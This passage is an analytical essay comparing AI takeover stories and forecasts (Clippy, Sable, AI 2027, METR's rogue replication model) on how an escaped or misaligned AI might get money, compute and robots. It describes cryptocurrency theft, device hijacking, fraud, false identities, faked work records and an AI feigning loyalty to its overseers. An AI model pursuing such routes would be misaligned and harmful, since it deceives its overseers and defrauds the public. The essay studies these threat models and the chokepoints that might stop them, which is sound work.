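An AI that steals its first million doesn't need customers, so the limits on what the Omegas could earn wouldn't apply to it. Its difficulties start when it spends the money, because it has to buy computing power before the victims notice, from companies that may want to know who the buyer is. It could skip the purchase by stealing computers instead, but other people's computers may not suit its work.

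Two well-known stories in which the AI steals its first resources run at very different speeds. In *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, the AI outgrows every human institution within a week. The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) needs about three years, mostly because the authors give it more obstacles.

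### A billion devices in a week

The headings in Gwern's story are lengths of time, from one second to one century. His AI begins as an experiment at a large technology company. After about a day of training, it comes to identify with Clippy, a villainous AI it has read about, and copies itself onto an outside computer, where it runs very slowly. It acquires nearly all its resources in the following week.

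| Day | What Clippy gains |
|---|---|
| Friday | Several hundred million dollars from a new cryptocurrency |
| Saturday | All the cloud computing it can find to rent |
| Sunday | About a billion internet-connected devices, and another $500 million |
| Tuesday | An experimental supercomputer |
| Thursday | A new version of itself, a thousand times larger |

Clippy hurries because it doesn't know whether its makers have noticed the escape. If they haven't, it would have better odds growing quietly over years or decades. But it has only one copy running and could lose everything at once, so it chooses speed. It later considers earning money from outsourced work or share trading, and rejects both as too slow. So Gwern has a reason to leave out gradual growth, though he calls Clippy's decision the biggest mistake it would ever make.

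Clippy spends $50 million an hour on rented computing, so $400 million would last eight hours. At $3 an hour per GPU, the price in the earlier invented example, $50 million an hour would rent almost 17 million GPUs. Gwern doesn't say when the story is set, and computing may be far cheaper by then. Even so, a buyer who took all the available capacity would push up the price, which he doesn't mention.

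He also doesn't say how much Clippy loses when it sells the stolen coins. The currency is worth a few billion dollars in total, and Clippy takes more than a fifth of the supply. If the total were $3 billion, a fifth would be worth $600 million at the old price, but selling that much at once would push the price down. Even if Clippy lost half the value, it would still have $300 million, so the theft is big enough to absorb a heavy conversion loss. It works only once, however, because the currency becomes worthless.

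Gwern's story does include a chokepoint. Cloud companies limit how much computing a new account can rent, and a customer who wants a million dollars' worth may have to talk to a sales representative first. Clippy applies for higher limits on all its accounts and gets what it needs within a day.

The stolen devices matter far more than the money. Rented hardware gives Clippy more than 100 times its previous computing power, and the devices raise that to more than 10,000 times. Their owners have already bought them and pay for the electricity, so Clippy no longer needs to spend money on compute.

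Clippy has a vast number of machines with poor connections between them. On the rented hardware, it gives up on training a new model from scratch and uses the machines to search through possible plans instead. On the stolen devices, each exchange of updates takes several hours, so people would shut the network down before Clippy could finish training a much larger model. Gwern gets around this problem by having Clippy discover a better training method, which compresses decades of training into days. The story therefore depends on an invention, as Yudkowsky's does, although Clippy can test a training method without waiting for a physical delivery.

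Gwern estimates that by the second Friday Clippy has used about 100,000 times as much computing as the original experiment. The estimate can be reconstructed in device-days. The experiment ran for a day on 4,096 chips, each worth at least eight ordinary devices, which makes 32,768 device-days. Half a billion devices running for seven days give 3.5 billion device-days, or about 107,000 times as much. But this treats eight devices in different houses as equal to one chip in a data centre, which some readers thought was absurd.

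### Would the theft have worked?

One of those readers, a cryptography researcher who had also written software for supercomputers, first objected to how Clippy gets its money. The researcher said that no practical currency does the type of calculation in which Clippy finds its flaw, because a job that takes a second would then take minutes or hours. Gwern replied that cryptocurrency designers make embarrassing and expensive mistakes all the time. The researcher is probably right about this flaw, but also named several others that would have served the plot better, so the AI could still have got its money. The researcher's main worry was that a writer who gets checkable details wrong may be no more reliable about AI.

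A second critic thought that spending the money would be harder than stealing it. Banks, exchanges and cloud companies all check large transactions, and the critic counted two to five such checks between stealing a little-known currency and buying anything useful with it. Some would involve documents, proof that a company exists and meetings in person. A commenter agreed that nobody was likely to turn a few hundred million dollars of cryptocurrency into computing without an identity check somewhere, but thought an AI could form a company and hire people to go to the meetings.

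The commenter's reply seems a good answer to whether Clippy could spend the money, but it doesn't explain how Clippy could do so on a Saturday. Registering a company, hiring staff and arranging meetings would probably take weeks. The reply in effect replaces the chokepoint with a delay, and Gwern's plot leaves little time for one because traders discover the theft within a day.

The same critic argued more broadly that if a general-purpose AI could find such valuable flaws, specialised programs would have found them earlier, and somebody else would already have taken the money and the badly protected computers. Another commenter replied that some companies' business is to find flaws and sell them to governments, which leaves the flaws unrepaired for years. The critic overstates the case, since large cryptocurrency thefts do happen. Still, competition could reduce how much Clippy could steal,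 because a billion devices with powerful processors and weak protection would attract other thieves too.

### Can scattered machines train a model?

The cryptography researcher also objected that an AI spread over ordinary internet connections would run at least 100,000 times slower than on its original hardware. A message crosses a supercomputer in less than 100 nanoseconds but takes tens of milliseconds to travel between two cloud data centres.

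Gwern answered that the penalty for training on scattered computers was more like five or ten times. Much of Clippy's work consists of separate trials that don't need to communicate, and volunteers had already trained a strong Go program, Leela Zero, on their home computers. A project that measured the penalty for training small models this way found it was about five times. That would deter anyone who could get a proper cluster, but an AI that has stolen more machines than it can connect could accept wasting some of them.

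Whether stealing the devices was worthwhile depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty is tenfold, Clippy's 10,000-fold gain shrinks to 1,000-fold. If it is 100,000-fold, Clippy ends up with a tenth of the useful computing power it started with.

Neither figure fits the story well. The researcher's ratio measures how long a message takes to arrive, and a delay of milliseconds barely slows a machine that can work alone for an hour. Gwern's figure comes from small models, and a model too big for any one device has to send data between devices even to produce a single answer. His own story suggests a penalty between the two. If each round of updates takes four hours, Clippy gets through at most 18 rounds between Tuesday and Thursday, whereas developers normally use many thousands to train a large model. Clippy makes up for this by learning far more from each round, and whether any AI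 could do that is an open question.

Gwern also said that Clippy needn't train in the way his critic imagined. It could train part of the model at a time, exchange less data, or take over a supercomputer or a large cloud cluster. It only has to train the big model once, anywhere, by any method that works. This is more convincing than the usual claim that a clever AI would think of something, because a supercomputer doesn't have the problem that scattered devices have, although its owner might notice the unauthorized use.

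### From 200,000 GPUs to 2,000

Yudkowsky and Soares give their AI, Sable, a much slower start. Sable belongs to a company called Galvanic and has an unusual "parallel scaling law", meaning that it performs better the more machines it runs on at once. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version of the story, collects the relevant passages from the book. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. A human would need about fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts, even if each of Sable's were worth only one word. At $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost Galvanic $9.6 million.

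Sable uses part of the night to plan its escape. After Galvanic releases it to business customers, the copies on their networks begin to cooperate, obtain Sable's weights and set up an unmonitored copy. According to SuperSummary's plot summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this copy has about 2,000 GPUs, one per cent of what Galvanic had given Sable. It would need 67 days to do as much thinking as Sable did that night. Since Sable performs better on more machines, the copy should also be less capable than Sable was when it made the plan.

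Good expected a clever machine to design a cleverer one, but Sable can't do that safely, and more money wouldn't solve this, its biggest problem. Ordinary training might change what it wants, and it doesn't yet understand itself well enough to improve itself by hand. It has the same difficulty controlling a successor that its makers had controlling it. According to Astral Codex Ten's review of the book, Sable wants to solve that problem first, which will take more resources than it has.

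Sable also needs people to maintain the data centres and electricity supply it runs on, so it can't simply kill everyone. Any other company might build a rival AI, so Sable sabotages their work. But it can't reach the computers that some military laboratories keep off outside networks.

SuperSummary's account gives enough dates to estimate how long Sable's takeover takes. Sable gathers resources quietly for two months, and after another three its main concern is rival AIs. It then causes a pandemic that gives people cancer. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and the story continues for two more years. Sable therefore takes 35 months, not counting the gaps between these periods, to understand itself well enough to improve itself safely. It then becomes superintelligent and needs about another week to develop molecular machines. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that the whole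 plan would take about a week.

Theft keeps Sable going until the pandemic, but it provides only a small part of what Sable ends up with. During the pandemic, which Sable caused, people themselves turn every GPU in the world over to a smaller version of Sable, because it can design a treatment for each patient. They also let AI take over the work of the dead and build factories for humanoid robots.

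### Which parts did the authors leave out?

The story never specifies how much money Sable needs. At $3 an hour each, 2,000 GPUs cost $6,000 an hour, $4.4 million a month or about $53 million a year. The summary mentions some combination of stolen cryptocurrency, bank fraud, blackmail and computing capacity diverted from existing data centres, but gives no amount for any of them. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that they offered several options wherever feasible to show that the story ends badly whichever one Sable takes.

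A list of options is a reasonable answer to the objection that one of them would fail, but it doesn't establish how much the others would bring in or how quickly. The omission is probably harmless here, because the sum needed is fairly modest. Clippy's first theft would keep 2,000 GPUs running for more than five years. Sable also poses as remote freelancers, and about 530 of them earning $100,000 a year each would cover the GPU bill. If it lost half its income to middlemen, it would need about 1,060. Getting that many jobs would take a lot of interviews, but an AI could attend many at once.

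The Astral Codex Ten review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects to parallel scaling, which makes the story's AI, Sable, more capable as soon as it runs on extra GPUs. The reviewer knows of nothing like it in reality and complains that it conveniently lets one AI go from safe to dangerous in a night. Parallel scaling also makes resources easier to use. Normally, an AI could use extra GPUs to run more copies of itself, but it would have to wait months to train a more capable model.

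The video version drops parallel scaling. Its Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in words, much as current models do, and AI in Context argues that a risky scenario needs no major breakthrough in design. This answers the complaint that the plot needs parallel scaling. But it means that extra compute adds less ability, since a thousand copies of a model aren't necessarily better than one at a problem it can't solve.

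The reviewer, who had worked on *AI 2027*, also found the thefts and the pandemic unnecessary. In *AI 2027*, companies and governments hand the AI control because it makes economic sense. In the reviewer's view, Yudkowsky and Soares were answering people who had doubted, twenty years earlier, that anyone would be so careless. Yudkowsky and Soares call their plot "especially slow" compared with other plausible ones in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, also on the website.

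Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, draws the opposite lesson from the obstacles in Sable's path. Each one is a place where people could stop a real system, for example by guarding the weights better. He also finds it implausible that nobody suspects an AI. In the story, intelligence agencies notice Sable's attacks but blame human hackers every time. If one agency had guessed correctly, Sable could have lost its bank accounts and rented machines while it still had only a few thousand GPUs. The story shows Sable waiting but leaves out most of what could happen to it in that time.

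### METR's estimate

Neither story contains a budget. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, comes closer to providing one. It analyzes AI systems that escape human control, support themselves and multiply. METR estimated that such systems would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured a substantial share of an existing type of email fraud against businesses. The systems wouldn't have to rely on large cloud companies for hardware, because ordinary gaming GPUs made up a large part of the world's capacity for running AI models.

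METR's researchers first thought that a shortage of computing power, a lack of income or action by the authorities might stop the growth. They mostly changed their minds and concluded that there was no decisive barrier to a population equivalent to thousands or even millions of people. Their conclusion assumes that a capable system has already got out and can compete with the criminals who run such frauds now.

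The lower end of that range is easier to believe than the upper end. At $3 an hour, $200 million a year pays for about 7,600 GPUs running continuously, nearly four times as many as Sable had. If each GPU did the work of one person, that would be 7,600 workers. A million workers would cost $26 billion a year, unless each GPU could do the work of more than a hundred people. The systems could look for other income, but any single type of fraud has a limit, as the Omegas' online tasks did.

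Buying the hardware might still be a chokepoint. In an online discussion of escaped AI systems, one participant thought it would be hard to stop them committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them paying for compute. Another doubted that stopping the payments would be easy, because it would mean controlling who could buy or rent a standard eight-GPU machine, which plenty of legitimate customers want.

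But a large model may not fit on one such machine. SuperSummary puts Sable's weights at eight terabytes. With 80 gigabytes of memory per GPU, a single copy would need at least thirteen eight-GPU machines with fast connections between them. With 24-gigabyte gaming GPUs, it would need 334 GPUs. So METR's answer works best for models small enough to run on a few GPUs. An escaped system as big as Sable running on gaming GPUs would have the same problem Clippy has with its scattered devices.

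### Losses, delays and chokepoints compared

| | Clippy | Sable | METR's escaped systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion loss | Gwern skips the falling price of the stolen coins and the rising price of computing | Yudkowsky and Soares skip it, along with all other sums | A large yearly income could absorb a good deal of it |
| Delay | Gwern shows slow exchanges between devices, and answers with a better training method | The authors show about three years of waiting | A yearly income implies steady growth, with no sudden windfall |
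| Chokepoints | Gwern shows limits on cloud accounts, and answers with a day of video calls | The authors show unreachable laboratories and a need for human workers, and answer the second with robots | METR answers that gaming GPUs offer a way round the cloud companies |

Including the losses that the stories leave out would change little in either one, since Clippy steals far more than it needs and Sable needs fairly little. Gwern's timetable for Clippy is more fragile. If the identity checks took three weeks, or the new training method didn't exist, Clippy would have to survive on stolen devices while their owners and several governments tried to get them back. Sable could tolerate these delays because it has planned for years of waiting. But 2,000 GPUs aren't enough for it to reach superintelligence, and it depends on people to hand over the rest of the GPUs it needs.

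## Stories in which people give the AI its resources

When Sable escaped, it went from 200,000 GPUs to about 2,000. If it had stayed, it would have kept all 200,000, and its owners would probably have bought it more. In some takeover scenarios the AI does stay, and it doesn't need to steal cryptocurrency or use false names, because a company or a state already owns the hardware and wants the AI to have plenty of it.

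*AI 2027* is the most detailed story of this kind. Its AI systems belong to OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By September 2027 OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, but it doesn't try to escape the data centre. As long as Agent-4 appears loyal, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility and will let it design the next model. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say an escape is possible but not the most likely course, because people would eventually notice and the AI would lose more than it gained. They add that an AI might leave anyway if it couldn't work out how to make its successor share its goals.

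### OpenBrain's money and machines

By late 2025 OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on data centres that draw 2 gigawatts of power. Their computing power is equivalent to 2.5 million H100s, the Nvidia GPU that the scenario uses as its unit. In 150 days they can train a model using 10^28 arithmetic operations, about 500 times as many as GPT-4 took. These figures are consistent, because 2.5 million chips that each do 10^15 operations a second and are busy 40% of the time would do about 1.3 × 10^28 operations in 150 days.

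In 2026 OpenBrain earns $35 billion and spends $40 billion on compute. An AI that had only its own earnings to live on would run down its savings at that rate. OpenBrain keeps growing, presumably because investors cover the difference.

OpenBrain's AI systems spend most of their effort on AI research. AI 2027 measures their contribution by how much faster the company finds better training methods than it would without AI help.

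| Date | Model | Copies doing research | Speed of research on methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Not given | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Not given | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 times |

Agent-5 follows in November, and by December OpenBrain has a superintelligence, which "AI 2027" defines as a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

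In March, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are worth 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster than a person could, yet research goes only four times faster. Research also depends on choosing which experiments to run and having enough compute to run them. Better methods account for only about half of AI progress, and the rest comes from adding hardware, which Agent-3 can't speed up. So a fourfold speedup in research on methods makes overall progress only about twice as fast. In June, OpenBrain is so short of compute that it decides not to start any more giant training runs and keeps improving the model it has.

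A high multiplier may not last long either. The authors give the example of a field in which ordinary research would halve the cost of training a given model once a year and reach its limits after five to ten years. With research going 100 times faster, the same five to ten halvings take 18 to 37 days, and then the cost levels off. A higher multiplier gets OpenBrain to the limits of its methods sooner, but Agent-4 becomes superintelligent only if those limits are far enough away.

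One of the later figures looks wrong. Agent-4 needs 4 × 10^28 operations of training, which would take about three weeks, according to the notes, on much of a cluster equal to 100 million H100s. But in August 2027 China has 10% of the world's compute and OpenBrain 20%, and another note implies that China's share is about 8 million H100s. OpenBrain would then have about 17 million. The same training run would take ten weeks on all of them, or about four months on the fraction that the three-week estimate seems to assume. The story goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months, so the delay would be noticeable, though it wouldn't stop OpenBrain.

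Governments also give resources. China merges its leading AI researchers into one group, led by a company called DeepCent, and gives the group nearly all of the country's AI chips. Chinese spies have also stolen Agent-2's weights for DeepCent, but the company still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of compute. The White House draws up a plan to take data centres from OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise the company's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, adding more hardware than an AI could get as quickly through freelance work or bank fraud.

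### Can research get round a shortage of hardware?

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario for general readers, explains the main bet behind it in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). Sceptics expect a shortage of compute to slow AI progress, and regulation and factory construction times to slow automation. If they are right about both, AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including the chip factories, then gets a little smarter again, and so on over decades.

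In *AI 2027*, the AI becomes superintelligent before it has automated much outside OpenBrain, so it doesn't have to wait for factories to be built first. The scenario treats this as possible because better methods get more out of the same chips. Factories come later, when a superintelligence can plan them, though Alexander doubts that they could be built as fast as his co-authors expect.

Research on methods also uses compute, since people find out which ideas work by trying them. Alexander partly accepts this objection. His team asked AI researchers how much faster they would go with many AI helpers and no extra compute, and most answered "somewhat faster". He expects these small gains to compound. This is weak evidence for a speed-up of 50 times, because the gains could also taper off, as in Yudkowsky's "fizzle".

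The forecast behind the story shows how much its timeline depends on the multipliers. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), a critique on the forum LessWrong, collects the forecast's median estimates of how long each stage would take if humans did all the research with no increase in compute.

| Stage | With human researchers only | Speed-up at the start of the stage | Time at that speed-up |
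|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 times | 8 months |
| From there to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | 9 months |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 times | 5 months |

The authors expect these stages to take more than a century without AI help. If each speed-up stays fixed until the next milestone, the stages take about 22 months. If the speed-up instead climbs steadily within each stage, reaching 2,000 at the end, they take nine or ten months, which is very close to the time the story allows. This reconstruction is rough, because the medians for each stage don't strictly add up to the median for the total. But it shows that the date of superintelligence in the story depends almost entirely on speed-ups that nobody has yet observed.

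### The slowest step

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If one hour of a ten-hour job can't go any faster, the whole job can never go more than ten times faster, however quickly the rest gets done. The LessWrong critic applied this to AI research, which includes collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking for safety as well as running experiments. If research consists of 200 activities, and AI gives hardly any help with ten that make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster. For a speed-up of 2,000, the work that AI can't help with would have to be less than 0.05%.

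*AI 2027* had anticipated the objection, pointing out that an AI with much better judgement about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of research even if it didn't run each one any faster. The critic agreed that better judgement would help, but doubted that it could make up for every slow activity.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a better reply, saying that the critic had misunderstood the milestones. A system counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if it is at least as good as the best people at whatever would otherwise be the slowest task. It also works about 30 times faster than they do. In the critic's example, the ten awkward activities would therefore go 30 times faster too, and the ceiling would rise from 100 to 3,000.

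The critic accepted Greenblatt's reply in *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew the objection as first stated. The reply supports a fast pace in the last stages, but it makes the date of the first stage less certain. If a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at nearly everything, it will be harder to build, and people will have to build it without one to help them. Even the superhuman coder may need very broad abilities. Lifland argued that coding projects lasting months are often vague and offer few intermediate results that a computer can check, so he expected AI to master them not much earlier than other fuzzy work. The critic took this to mean that a superhuman coder would already be close to AGI.

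It also does nothing to ease the shortage of compute. One commenter suggested that better judgement could make each experiment more than 100 times as useful. The commenter estimated that the best employee of an AI company gets about ten times as much out of a given amount of compute as a typical employee does. An AI that was ahead of the best employee by two such tenfold gaps would get 100 times as much as that employee. The arithmetic is right, but it extends a guess about people to a level of skill far beyond any person's, where the guess can't be checked.

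Another commenter asked the critic to imagine a company with only 300 mediocre researchers who think 100 times more slowly than usual. The commenter argued that it would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI with the same compute, so researchers who are faster, better and more numerous should make much faster progress. This is less persuasive than it sounds, because slower thinking can delay a project almost without limit, while faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for experiments. Suppose thinking and waiting for experiments each take up half of a project. If the thinking goes 100 times slower, the project takes about 50 times as long. If it goes 100 times faster, the project still takes just over half as long. To speed up the project 50 times, the AI must be able to manage with far fewer or far smaller experiments, which is the same assumption that Yudkowsky's nanotechnology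 plan needed.

### Several hundred million workers

Takeover may not require a superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky imagines AI systems that are only as capable as people but exist in very large numbers, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The training compute could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, so the company that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year without buying new chips. For comparison, the world has about five billion people of working age.

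If the training took four months, the same hardware could fit those 300 million years into the next four months by running about 950 million copies at once. *AI 2027* gets a similar result from different assumptions. OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed, which is equivalent to six million copies at human speed. All of its compute would therefore run the equivalent of about 100 million.

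This conversion is easy because the company already has the machines. But chips that are running workers can't train the next model, and it isn't clear what hundreds of millions of new workers would do. Karnofsky suggests that they could earn money and rent more hardware, which might bring their number into the billions. If 300 million copies earned $50,000 a year each, they would take in $15 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's annual output. However, they would be competing with one another for customers, so the price of their work would fall long before they earned that much. They could still be very rich, but multiplying the number of copies by a human salary greatly overestimates their income.

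Karnofsky thinks people would create all these copies because it is profitable. The AI systems would mostly behave themselves while their numbers grew, as a discontented population does before a revolution. People could shut down the sites where most of the servers are, so the AI systems would need somewhere safe to run, perhaps on property that human allies had bought for them, or on the company's own servers, hidden by faked records of useful work.

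He also considers what would happen if people were more careful and ran only a few such systems. Most of the world's computers would then be doing something less valuable, so a single AI that broke into some of them could earn money, rent more and multiply with little competition. If millions of such systems were already running, an escaped AI would have to outbid them for every server and would do better to keep its job.

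### Why people would hand over control

*Takeover Not Required* applies the same reasoning to power grids, finance and the internet. The essay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, but it gives one author's view. It argues that a dangerous AI won't have to seize important systems because people will have connected it to them already. In its example, two investment firms use equally good AI systems to choose trades. One employs a team to study every recommendation, and the other follows them without checking. If the AI really is better than human traders, the second firm makes many more trades and much more money.

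Competition also makes the decision hard to reverse. If a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI and used to save 100 without it, switching the AI off would kill 100 people a week. In the essay's example, the US government considered cutting off electricity for two minutes as a tribute when Thomas Edison died in 1931. It gave up the idea after protests about the cost and the danger, although people had managed without electricity not long before.

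This explains why an AI might get access to a great many systems better than it explains why the most dangerous AI would. The essay assumes that companies immediately connect their most capable system to anything that makes money. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain instead keeps Agent-2 and Agent-4 to itself to do research, and sells the public a smaller version of Agent-3. Agent-5 reaches the wider economy only in 2028, when it is already superintelligent. Adoption also takes time. Even in this scenario, slow procurement rules delay the US Department of Defense's use of OpenBrain's models.

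Two other stories from 2025 differ mainly in how much the AI has to plot. In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, a company hands more and more of its research to its own model, which gains control of the company's computers from the inside before moving against anyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a loss of control that needs no plot. It argues that governments and businesses look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers, and that they will have less reason to care what people want as AI takes over those roles. No AI has to acquire resources in this account, because the institutions that already own them gradually come to run on AI.

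### How fast the real companies have grown

The companies that build AI show how fast a lawful business with eager investors can grow. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). In September 2026, Axios put it near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and six weeks earlier The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion, so the Axios figure may be too high or measure something slightly different. Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), which also cites an unnamed source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion at the end of July.

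If these reports are roughly right, both companies already earn money much faster than OpenBrain, which earns $35 billion in 2026. OpenAI's revenue doubled about every seven months in 2025 and has doubled about every five months since. That is extraordinary for a business of this size but slow by the standards of the stories. The Omegas' film company took less than three weeks to double even after its growth had slowed.

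Demand doesn't seem to be holding the companies back. According to Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026. The company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold annual growth. The business therefore roughly tripled in three months, when Anthropic had prepared for it to grow by less than 80%.

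Hardware spending grows more slowly than that. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet has raised its to between $195 billion and $205 billion, Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July. The original $725 billion is more than five times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the money has to come from the four companies' other businesses and from lenders, so AI is still a long way from paying for its own growth.

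Money can't always buy the hardware at once, either. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the fast memory that AI chips need, announced in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. A month later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had chips he couldn't plug in because he was short of buildings with power. Some American utilities require operators of new data centres to commit to paying for electricity for years whether they use it or not, and getting approval for a grid connection can take longer than building the data centre. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the largest one in operation at about 946 megawatts. OpenBrain's 6 gigawatts in 2026 would take more than six data centres of that size.

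Resource growth does compound, but each cycle takes months, and the slow part is turning money into working machines. An AI inside one of these companies would avoid the identity checks that could have stopped Clippy, but it would still have to wait for memory and electricity, as its owners do.

### What happens to friction when the AI is given everything

Losses matter least in these stories. OpenBrain can spend more than it earns, and *AI 2027* explicitly shows that most of Agent-3's labour is wasted for lack of compute. Karnofsky leaves out the fall in the price of AI labour, but his AI copies need no income to start with, so the falling price affects only how many more copies they could add.

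The delays are more important. *AI 2027* relies on better methods to avoid the wait for new hardware, which works only if its assumption about experiments is right. It says less about the hardware that OpenBrain does need. Between late 2025 and August 2027, the company's compute grows nearly sevenfold, from 2.5 million H100s to about 17 million by the scenario's proportions, and no memory shortage or late grid connection delays it. A year's wait for power wouldn't make the rest of the story impossible, but it would give OpenBrain's rivals time to catch up.

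When an AI's owners buy its resources, suppliers and banks have little power over it, but the owners can still cut it off. In AI 2027, a joint committee of OpenBrain and the government considers evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and in October 2027 it votes six to four to keep using it. In a second ending, the committee decides to slow down and humans stay in control. In the first ending, Agent-5 later keeps its access by giving good advice and by ordinary lobbying, and according to AI 2027, the skill of a typical corporate lobbyist would be enough. That may be true after the vote, but the committee could have cut Agent-4 off from everything it had if two more members had voted against using it.

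## From computers to mines, chip plants and robots

Agent-4 also depended on people with no vote on OpenBrain's committee to run the power stations that supplied the data centres, replace failed chips and make new ones. Sable needs people for the same work after its escape, and so would an AI that owned every GPU in the world. If humans die or stop cooperating, the AI eventually has to replace them with machines, which requires mines, factories and robots as well as computers.

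In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR counts AI systems as self-sufficient only if they could go on copying themselves indefinitely after every human had dropped dead. Just to keep running, the systems would need robots to repair their power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient and fit more copies onto the same hardware. Once these improvements ran out, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

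Cotra points out in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that even AI systems able to do all this might struggle to build the necessary robots quickly after humans died if humans had kept the job of maintaining power stations. She doesn't expect people to keep such jobs for long. She thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by at most a couple of years once the systems could do the work.

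The AI systems wouldn't have to do the work well, though. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses the word "adequacy" for the point at which machines can produce anything at all in an industry without people. Farming hasn't reached that point, because although tractors and combine harvesters have raised yields enormously, the harvest would fall to zero if nobody could farm. At "supremacy", a much later point, output would rise if the people left. An AI that had killed everyone could survive with bare adequacy in making chips and electricity, even if output fell catastrophically at first.

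Nobody has counted how many people the AI would have to replace. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

### A million robots a month

The robot build-up in *AI 2027* begins in 2028. By then, Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's computers and advises much of the American government. It convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case about the US in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones, where the government waives its usual rules and an AI does the planning. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay, and Agent-5 tells them through phones and augmented-reality glasses how to build each part of a factory.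 Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

To justify this speed, Kokotajlo and his co-authors point to the Second World War, when the United States and other countries switched car factories to making planes and tanks and redirected raw materials. They expect superintelligent managers to do something similar, but faster. The wartime example is decent evidence for a sudden jump in output but weaker evidence for the growth that follows, because a country can convert its existing factories only once and then has to build new ones.

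For the later growth, they instead compare a car plant with its output. A modern plant produces its own weight in cars in about a year, so a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in about that time. But a factory contains presses and precision tools, which are harder to make than the same weight of cars. They put the doubling time at about a year if the zones had to be self-sufficient, and less while the zones can trade with everyone else. They also say that economic growth in the story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold. Since the world economy now doubles about every twenty years, that would mean doubling about every eight months.

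If robot production also doubled every eight months from the end of 2028, the zones would make about 43 million robots by mid-2030, when the AI in the story kills almost everyone. By Cotra's guess, that might be about enough to replace the people the AI needs, especially since robots can work day and night. But 43 million seems far too few for an economy that has already filled large parts of the ocean, so growth would have to speed up a lot before then.

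### How fast can robots build robots?

The research group Forethought tried to estimate such speeds from economic data in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). It expects the growth to begin with human workers, continue with robots and end with microscopic machines.

At first, AI directs people by watching them through phone cameras and sensors, advising each one and reorganising whole factories. Forethought estimates that this would roughly double what the average worker produces, that better-run firms would triple output again, and that the number of manual workers could double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplying these gains and rounding down gives about ten times today's physical output. A reader on LessWrong doubted that the number of manual workers could double, because they already far outnumber office workers worldwide. Without that doubling, the gain is about sixfold. The gain happens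 only once, but it requires no new robots.

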